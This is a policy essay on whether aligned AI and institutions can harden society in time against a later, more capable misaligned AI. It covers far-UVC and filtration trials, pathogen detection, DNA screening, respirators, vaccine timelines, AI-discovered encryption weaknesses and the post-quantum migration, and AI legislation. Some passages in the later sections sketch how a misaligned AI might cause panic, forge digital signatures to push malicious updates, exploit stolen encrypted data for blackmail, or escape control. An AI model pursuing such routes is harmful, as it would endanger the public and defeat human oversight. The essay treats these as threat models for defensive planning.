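He still thinks defenders can win if they are willing to pay, because a pathogen has to enter a body to harm it. Walls and filters block microbes that nobody has seen before, and heat and ultraviolet light destroy them. These defenses could therefore work even against a misaligned AI that arrives late and is far more capable than the aligned systems, but only where people have installed them.

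Snyder-Beattie's plan, *The Four Pillars*, starts with masks, protected buildings and early detection. These would keep society running until scientists developed vaccines or drugs, the fourth pillar. He thinks the first three might give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

### Clean air in test chambers and care homes

An air filter uses a fan to pull air through dense fibers that trap particles. Germicidal lamps damage microbes with ultraviolet light. Conventional lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or aim them above people's heads. *Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength and can shine directly into occupied rooms because, according to the review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, their light penetrates living cells poorly. *Far UVC*, a slide deck on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, adds that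 the lamps significantly affect air quality only above current dose limits and in very airtight rooms.

Far-UVC light works very well in test chambers. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) put five far-UVC lamps in a small room and continuously released bacteria into it (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*). The lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent at their brightest setting and by 92 percent at a setting based on stricter exposure guidelines.

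The second result was equivalent to 35 extra changes of air per hour. If a room already has V changes an hour and the lamps add the equivalent of E, the share of microbes left in the air is

V / (V + E).

The chamber had three air changes an hour, so the share was 3/38, or about 8 percent. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) also found a large drop in airborne virus in a room where people were working. But they measured virus in the air, and people can still infect one another elsewhere.

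Trials that count infections have been much less encouraging. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two zones and ran the units in one zone at a time, alternating between the two. Residents had 227 respiratory infections while the units were on and 248 while they were off. The estimated reduction was 9 percent, with a plausible range from a 23 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. A later analysis of the trend over the whole study found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week, which was statistically significant.

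Even the most favorable end of that range falls far short of the fourfold cut that Buterin guessed cleaner air could achieve. One likely reason is that the units ran only in shared spaces such as corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. If they removed 90 percent of the virus in those spaces, but only a tenth of infections happened there, total infections would fall by 9 percent.

Filters did no better in a British trial described in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* Researchers gave portable filters to 48 nursing homes and found no reduction in winter respiratory infections compared with 47 others. Critics replied that the filters were too small and often off. A home counted as compliant if it used them at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly chose the lowest setting because of the noise. Two outside scientists calculated that the filters changed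 the air only once or twice an hour, while US guidance recommends five changes.

Hardening depends on whether filters can stop disease, for which the trial is therefore poor evidence, and also on what happens when somebody delivers them to busy buildings and leaves, which the trial tests well.

Far-UVC has had one trial of this kind. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared two Danish care homes that had far-UVC lamps to ten that didn't. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer infections treated in hospital, after adjustment for age. The home that also had them in residents' rooms had 31 percent fewer, a difference that chance could explain. This is puzzling, because if the lamps caused the first result, the second home should have done at least as well. The researchers did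 not assign homes at random, at least one of them was affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer, and they call the findings preliminary.

Better evidence is coming slowly. Researchers registered the randomized trial *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)* in 2021, but in June 2026 Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes, and it was still running. In May 2026 a French team published its plan for a trial of ultraviolet devices in nursing homes (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues 2026, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*). In October CHAIR, a Canadian group that promotes such technology, announced hospital pilots, but it had signed only letters of intent (*Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention*, 2026). The Australian trial took 110 weeks,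 several times as long as any lead that testers have measured for closed models over open-weight ones.

### Who pays for clean air

The equipment is affordable for many buildings in rich countries. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, Jeff Kaufman compares the five-year cost of cleaning the air in a 30-square-meter room. A $500 far-UVC lamp and the cheapest good filter each cost about $53 for every air change per hour. But at full speed the filter is too loud for easy conversation, and running it at half speed doubles its cost to $106. In a room eight times as large, the lamp costs $230 and the quieter filter $848 for the same rate of cleaning. The lamp's cost rises less because its light reaches farther in a bigger space.

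One reader of Kaufman's post pointed out that the same lamp costs about nine months' pay at Nigeria's minimum wage. Kaufman suggested a filter instead, which would also remove dust but still costs nearly two months' pay.

The total cost is high in rich countries too. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that upgrading every commercial building in the United States would cost about $214 billion at current prices. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* cites a range of $120 billion to $420 billion for all US buildings and says current systems are too expensive for wide use.

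Snyder-Beattie's plan would prepare instructions that let ordinary people seal and filter a building within two weeks of an emergency, using materials already at hand or in storage. It is far cheaper because it doesn't upgrade most buildings in advance. He estimates that developing and testing the instructions might cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the plan worked, it would enormously shorten the time needed to harden buildings. But he calls the idea speculative, and the nursing-home trial shows how much can go wrong when untrained people run even a finished product.

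Far-UVC also lacks a natural buyer. *Exploring Far-UVC* attributes this to the lack of a single regulator whose approval would reassure the public. Without one, no company wants to pay for the expensive trials that cautious institutions expect. *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* argues that strong trials could attract investors but might not solve the problem that much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. A restaurant that installs lamps also protects its customers' families and colleagues, but it can't charge them. Companies will therefore buy too little clean air on their own, so an AI-driven economic boom won't automatically supply enough.

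### Watching for new diseases

Detection is much easier to install because it doesn't have to reach everyone. Most wastewater monitoring looks for pathogens on a list. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads a large sample of all the genetic material in sewage or a swab, so it could also detect a new pathogen. Since 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has sequenced swabs from volunteers arriving at airports, and it later added wastewater from aircraft. *The Four Pillars* reports that using metagenomic sequencing to catch unknown, slow-acting diseases was still at the pilot stage in October 2025.

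Snyder-Beattie wants a system that would recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world had caught it. If infections double every three days, the system would have to detect the disease when about 0.1 percent of people have had it. Nine more doublings, taking 27 days, would bring it to half the world. He thinks a first version could be running by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year.

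Sampling arithmetic supports some of this optimism. If one traveler in a thousand carries the new pathogen, a random group of 1,000 travelers includes at least one carrier 63 percent of the time, and a group of 5,000 does so more than 99 percent of the time. The laboratory must still find the pathogen in the sample and realize that it matters. Speed also matters, because if cases double every three days, they grow fivefold during a week's wait for laboratory results.

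AI can help a lot here, since much of the work is analysis. But a warning only gives people time to protect themselves, for example by putting on masks they already own.

### Screening DNA orders

An earlier defense is to stop an attacker from getting the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence looks dangerous before they produce it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but no worldwide rule requires it. Screening obstructs many biological routes at once, which, as the earlier arithmetic showed, helps more than closing any one of them. A gap in screening at one supplier weakens the protection the others provide.

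Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that an attacker with frightening instructions from an AI would still need physical materials, which are not trivial to obtain. He also expects AI to eventually help screeners more than attackers, because checking whether something is dangerous should be easier than designing it. This seems plausible when both sides have similar models. But a late entrant with a much better model might design something the screeners' older AI fails to recognize.

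Screening has a large practical advantage over the other defenses in this section because it is mostly software and suppliers can install improvements in days. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, for example, is building tools that predict what a sequence would do, so that they can flag designs that resemble nothing on a list.

### Masks that buy time

Masks are the simplest of these defenses and need the least new technology. Snyder-Beattie favors *elastomeric respirators*, reusable rubber masks that typically let through less than 1 percent of particles. Their filters last six months in use, and the masks last more than ten years in storage. If the masks also filter exhaled air, exposure between two wearers falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. He thinks this would stop even measles from spreading between them.

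A country wouldn't need a respirator for everybody at first. Different studies suggest that protecting between 12 million and 45 million American workers would keep power, water, hospitals and other essential services going while everyone else stayed home. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million for under $500 million. That is less than $17 each, below the $20 to $80 he lists as the usual price, so the plan depends on making them more cheaply.

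In October 2025 he was still looking for someone to run the nonprofit that would manufacture and distribute the masks. Governments could buy them now, without waiting for aligned AI, and each year they delay leaves less time for hardening.

People have to take masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean rooms. The plan assumes that people would wear masks properly if infection meant almost certain death. That is reasonable for a disease that is visibly killing people, but less so for one that spreads before anyone feels ill.

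### From a published sequence to half the world

Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, and this table shows how long each step took. The first two steps are for Moderna's vaccine. The third ends when Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first Covid-19 vaccine authorized after a large trial.

| Step | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's sequence | January 11, 2020 | – |
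| Researchers settle on a vaccine design | January 13, 2020 | 2 days |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16, 2020 | 63 days |
| First authorization after a large trial | December 2, 2020 | 261 days |
| Half the world has had at least one dose | Early November 2021 | About 11 months |

Authorization took 326 days in all, and reaching half the world's people took about as long again. By then, fewer than one in 20 people in low-income countries had received a dose. At the end of 2022, nearly three years after scientists published the sequence, only about a quarter had.

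Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aim to have a new vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days. For Covid-19, that would have meant a vaccine by April 20, 2020, more than seven months earlier than the real one. But if delivery had still taken 11 months, half the world would have waited more than 14 months for a first dose. That is twice as long as the longest lag AISI measured for open-weight models in 2026.

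Unlike filters and masks, a vaccine against a new pathogen can't be finished until the pathogen is known. Defenders can use a lead to build factories, prepare trial sites and develop methods that suit many diseases, but the last part of the work has to happen during the outbreak.

A very fast disease could infect half the world before a vaccine was ready. Starting from a single case, that would take about 32 doublings. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, it would take 96 days, so a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late even if work began with the first patient. Real epidemics usually slow down as people become immune or change their behavior, but these figures explain why Snyder-Beattie describes his plan as a way to buy time.

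Suppose an outbreak is detected after 0.1 percent of people have had the disease, and masks and clean air then stretch the doubling time from three days to 12. The nine doublings from there to about half the population would take 108 days instead of 27. A vaccine might just be ready by then, but there would be no time to make and deliver billions of doses. To protect most people until they could be vaccinated, the other measures would have to stop the outbreak from growing at all.

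### Which steps AI could shorten

Designing the vaccine took two of the 326 days, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved only two days. AI could help more by predicting which designs will fail, planning trials and analyzing results as they arrive. It is much less clear how AI could make a human immune system respond faster. A trial also has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the virus to tell whether the vaccine works, unless regulators accept indirect evidence such as blood tests.

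OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It says that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public trust. Its plan covers vaccines and treatments, early warning, diagnostics and better respiratory protection.

In May, OpenAI had announced a program to put such ideas into practice. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, for developers of new defenses. Fourth Eon was one of the first developers to get access. CEPI is also getting access to support the 100 Days Mission, and scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are studying how such tools can help them choose better candidates for treatments. The program resembles Project Glasswing. If it succeeds, it will probably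 produce more good designs that have to wait for trials and factories, much as Glasswing produced more reports that had to wait for maintainers.

Optimists reply that AI won't remain software. Aligned systems could direct robots that build factories, make filters and install them. The United States has about six million commercial buildings. To use invented figures, if a crew of four needed a week for each building, finishing them all in six months would take about 230,000 crews, or more than 900,000 workers. The country would struggle to find that many spare electricians and fitters. But in the *AI 2027* scenario, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so one month's output would be enough.

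The reply is convincing about filters and factories if the robots exist before the late entrant does. But software abilities are advancing much faster than factories can grow, so a dangerous biology model could easily arrive before the robots. Even with robots, doctors would still have to wait for immune systems to respond, and owners would have to let the machines into their buildings.

### Cheap protection that people don't use

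Lower prices don't guarantee that people will use a defense. The British nursing homes received their filters free but ran many of them on low or not at all. Kristensen and colleagues found a few of the lamps in their trial unplugged. These were organized trials in buildings full of people at high risk from infection, so a program covering offices and homes could well do worse.

AI could help people install equipment, notice when it has stopped and explain why it matters. Better design might achieve more, because people are likely to leave on a silent lamp that needs no attention but may tire of a loud filter and switch it off. Somebody still has to decide to pay for protection in years without a pandemic.

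Critics of relying on defensive technology also warn that it can make attackers more willing to use biological weapons. A government that fears its weapon will infect its own people has a reason not to use it, and very good protection at home would weaken that reason. This is a real concern about states, but it matters less for a misaligned AI, which never had that reason.

### How soon the protection might be needed

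The best public experiment on whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned some to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks.

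Among participants with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Only nine people completed them, so this comparison could have missed a substantial effect. When the researchers pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. But they rated its help lower as the weeks passed, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

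This result is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about a late entrant, which would have a newer model and might have skilled people or automated laboratories working for it. The result is also a reason to expect less from defense, because the need for practical laboratory skill limits the scientists who develop countermeasures too.

Developers' own ratings give more reason for concern. In July 2025 OpenAI for the first time treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" capability in biology. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos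 5.2* but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

A company can apply ratings like these as a precaution, before anyone has shown that a model could cause a disaster. The ratings also don't measure how far open-weight models trail in biology. If that lag is similar to the four to six months that testers find for general ability, open-weight models matched ChatGPT agent in biology around the end of 2025, most of a year before CHAIR announced the Canadian hospital pilots.

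## How fast institutions act

Many of the slow steps in hardening are decisions. Regulators have to approve equipment, hospitals have to budget for it, and legislatures may have to require it. Optimists expect aligned AI to strengthen the institutions that make these decisions before a late entrant arrives. In 2026 governments and companies had to speed up the replacement of weakened encryption, decide who could use the strongest AI models, and draft laws about them. How quickly they acted is some evidence about whether the optimists are right.

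### Weaknesses the leaders found first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so neither careful programming nor a proof that the code follows its specification removes them.

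The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected methods or explained how they found the weaknesses, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

Everyone else learned about this in pieces. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also urged other organizations to switch.

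Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had heard about it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses.

The leading developers looked for weaknesses before releasing their models, found some and told a government that could act. This supports the optimists' claim that a civilization with most of the research capacity will find out about new dangers first. But it is a single case, and a hostile government that had found the same weaknesses earlier would have kept quiet about them.

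Secrecy also makes the repairs harder to plan. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the main older methods that post-quantum standards replace. According to a December article by Bloomingbit, the Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. An organization with many old systems and no classified briefing can't tell which ones to replace first.

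### A confusing week

Two days before the NSA's advice, Anthropic had separately reported that its unreleased models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. Someone following the news could have come to doubt the new encryption on Monday, then concluded on Wednesday that they had to adopt it immediately.

The Monday result is no reason to delay the switch to the new encryption standards. Anthropic had shared it on November 16 with several outside cryptographers, whose conclusions appear in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the new attack needs vastly more computing than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be much too few to break the weakest versions of the standards.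 Breaking the old encryption would take a far smaller quantum computer, so they advised organizations to continue the switch.

However, they expect the attack to improve, and they strongly recommended that standards bodies approve more methods that rely on different mathematics, even if those run more slowly. Otherwise all the new encryption could share a single weakness. An earlier warning came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, another method designed to withstand quantum computers. No working product depended on HAWK.

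*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin's price plunged. The government and the two companies coordinated their statements five days after the first announcement. That is quick for institutions, but a misaligned AI that wanted to cause panic could do a lot in five days.

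### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

A replacement was ready in December 2026 only because cryptographers had been preparing for a different danger, quantum computers, which they had long expected to break the older methods eventually. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers worldwide for alternatives in 2016.

| Step | Date | Time since NIST's request |
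|---|---|---|
| NIST asks for proposals | December 20, 2016 | – |
| NIST announces its first choices | July 2022 | 5½ years |
| NIST publishes the first three standards | August 13, 2024 | 7⅔ years |
| New US national security purchases must use post-quantum methods | January 1, 2027 | 10 years |
| Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch | First half of 2027 | About 10½ years |
| Federal deadline for key establishment | December 31, 2030 | 14 years |
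| Federal deadline for digital signatures | December 31, 2031 | 15 years |

The first two dates come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *NIST FIPS 203, 204, and 205 Finalized*. The third comes from *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), which NIST still updates. Cybersecurity Dive reported the federal deadlines, which apply to agencies' most valuable systems.

If NIST had started only when the AI companies found the weaknesses, and had worked at the same pace, it would have published its first standards in 2034. AI could shorten the process considerably. NIST spent much of the time letting cryptographers try to break the candidates, and the HAWK result suggests AI is already good at this.

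AI would save less time on installation. Organizations have to find every place where they use the old encryption, test replacements and discard equipment that nobody can update. Even the current federal deadlines leave more than six years between the first standards and the switch. The journalist Greg Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that the previous deadline was 2035. President Trump moved it up in an executive order on June 22, 2026, almost six months before the companies' announcement.

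Officials did the paperwork quickly. The order gave the White House budget office 90 days to issue instructions to agencies (House Republican Policy Committee, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026), and the office issued them within three days (Kelley, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*, 2026). NIST published a roadmap on October 27 (Dille, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, 2026). But a pilot project to demonstrate the switch to quantum-proof encryption on a few selected systems has until the end of 2027.

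Companies that control their own software can move much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to post-quantum encryption to take several more years, but brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, also has a 2027 target, according to The Rundown AI's *Big Tech urges faster encryption upgrades after AI discoveries* (2026), while Google's is 2029. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption and that people whose devices update automatically will get the rest of the protection without doing anything.

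That 70 percent measures traffic, most of which probably passes through a few large services. A water company's pumps send very little data, so the figure could reach 99 percent while the pumps still used the old methods. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and the NCSC did not change it after the discovery.

### Would it be finished in time?

Nobody has said how long rivals will need to find the same weaknesses. If the companies' unreleased models are six months ahead of public models, and open-weight models are seven months behind the public ones, somebody with an open-weight model could find the weaknesses about 13 months after the companies did, around the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished their switch by then if they kept to their plans. Google might need another year or more, and federal agencies would still have three years before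 their first deadline.

The real delay could be longer, because open-weight models may be further behind in difficult mathematics, and someone would still have to turn the weakness into a usable attack. It could also be shorter, now that rivals know a weakness exists. Either way, this example is fairly favorable to defenders, who had a finished replacement and a warning from the people who found the danger. Even so, large parts of the government may be exposed for years.

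It is already too late for new encryption to protect some information. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means, and changing the encryption later won't affect the copies they already hold. A late entrant that bought or stole those copies might find plans, passwords still in use, or material for blackmail.

The order of the two federal deadlines also makes more sense against spies than against a takeover. Agencies have to replace *key establishment* first, in which two computers agree on a secret key for scrambling their messages. This protects further messages from being recorded and read later. *Digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or program and that nobody has altered it, come second. But a misaligned AI might gain more from forging signatures, because a machine that accepts a forged software update will run whatever code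 the AI has put in it. The companies have not said whether the new weaknesses affect key establishment or digital signatures.

### Who may use the strongest models

Defenders also need permission to use the best models, and so far AI companies have mostly decided who gets it. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on September 1 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first. A company can make such a choice in days. But both companies were also preparing to go public, and wide releases bring in revenue.

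A week before OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an industry letter calling for urgent work on cyber defense. The signatories wrote that decisive action could turn "the defenders' window" into a much more secure digital world, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Defenders' ability to use that window depends partly on the two companies' access rules.

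Governments can act just as fast when they want to stop something. In June 2026 Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported that Anthropic had suspended its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export control order. This family of models was soon back in use. Britain's AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, and by November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked first among public models.

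An order like this is an imprecise way to protect a lead, because it takes the models away from defenders as well as attackers and has no effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If defenders have a six-month lead and go without their best model for two of those months, they lose a third of their time while the followers keep working. But the same power could be very valuable against a late entrant if officials know which company to call and the company still controls its AI.

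Institutions also need people who understand the technology to make good decisions about it. The US government's Tech Force set out in 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists, but Nextgov reported in May 2026 that it had hired ten. AI could do some of the work those technologists would have done, but officials without technical staff would find it hard to tell whether the AI was doing it properly.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

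Models that companies keep internal can still help outsiders, as the encryption discovery shows. The companies didn't have to share the models, because a short report is enough to warn people about a mathematical weakness. This works well for flaws in methods or programs that everybody uses, but badly for a hospital's private network, where somebody has to run a capable model on that network to find the mistakes in it. Keeping the best models internal would therefore protect shared software much better than it would protect the organizations that use it. The companies' staff would also have to choose what to search.

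### From a bill to a working rule

Laws could settle these questions in advance, but the United States has barely started writing them. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

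Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. That might stop a careless company, but it wouldn't apply to a model the company used only internally. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would go further in some ways by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

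Eighteen months from the bill's passage in Congress is a reasonable time to set up a regulator, but AI would change a great deal in the meantime. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would be able to handle tasks 32 times as long when the regulator began work as when the bill passed. With AISI's slower estimate for hacking, a doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks would be about 14 times as long. Eighteen months is also two and a half to four and a half times the measured lag of open-weight models in hacking.

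A bill can allow for this by giving the regulator broad powers instead of fixed technical rules. AI companies have reasons to resist that. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. It might be impossible to prove this about a late entrant until it had already begun to attack. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that overrode some state laws.

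American law would not bind a developer in another country, so a complete defense also needs agreements between governments. Talks between the United States and China made a little progress in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

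US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this was not in any written statement released after the talks. The incident channel could be useful if a misaligned AI escaped in one country and the other had to help contain it, but nothing the two governments have announced would stop anyone from building a misaligned AI. A verified limit like the one Kokotajlo's group imagines in *AI 2040: Plan A* is a long way off.

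### Acting before the harm

When Buterin proposed his defenses, Yudkowsky objected that people do not build protective AI before the harm appears. He doubted that they would pay for it while the danger still looked hypothetical.

The history of post-quantum cryptography is partly a counterexample to Yudkowsky's objection. NIST began work on its standards in 2016, when no quantum computer could threaten ordinary encryption, and finished them before AI made them urgent. But many of the organizations that were supposed to install them waited. Whitehouse complained that some saw the British deadlines as more optional than intended, and he rejected the excuse that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up". The objection therefore applies more to installing defenses than to inventing them. A small group of experts can develop defenses against a hypothetical danger on a modest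 budget, but installing them requires thousands of organizations to spend money on protection from something that hasn't hurt them yet.

Optimists can reply that AI will improve institutions. Christiano expects it to help people negotiate and enforce agreements. Better forecasts might also persuade people to act earlier, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

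Cheap forecasts of this quality could help a lot with ordinary planning. A water company could ask when open-weight models will probably be able to break into its control system, and a regulator could ask the same about every company it oversees. If an accurate forecast came a year before the capability, and people acted on it immediately, they would have an extra year to secure these systems.

But these contests mostly reward forecasts of events that happen within months and usually have many precedents. They are weaker evidence of whether AI can foresee a new kind of attack. The encryption case shows how hard that is, because governments had planned for quantum computers, but AI found the weaknesses by doing mathematics. The replacement standards held up only because they use different mathematics from the methods now in doubt.

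People also have to believe the forecasts and change their plans. In June 2026 intelligence agencies jointly warned about AI-driven cyberattacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Trump's order of the same month gave federal agencies until the end of 2030 to finish the first part of their switch to new encryption. The warning and the order concerned different threats, and old equipment is hard to replace whatever the deadline. Still, a more accurate forecast probably wouldn't have helped an agency that already had this warning but lacked the staff or money to move faster.

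AI might help more with enforcement. It could search an agency's software for old encryption, compare the results with what the agency had reported, and repeat the check every week. That would make a deadline much harder to ignore. It could also check whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit on training, without revealing the company's secrets to a rival.

There is much less evidence about negotiation than about forecasting. AI could draft terms and look for bargains that both sides would prefer to no agreement, but a government may refuse a good bargain because it expects the other side to cheat. An AI inspector that both sides trusted would reduce this fear, but it would need access to each country's most important data centers. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which humanity loses after two governments trust a joint AI to keep the peace. Each government would want strong evidence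 that the inspector was aligned before letting it in, and gathering that evidence would use up part of the lead.
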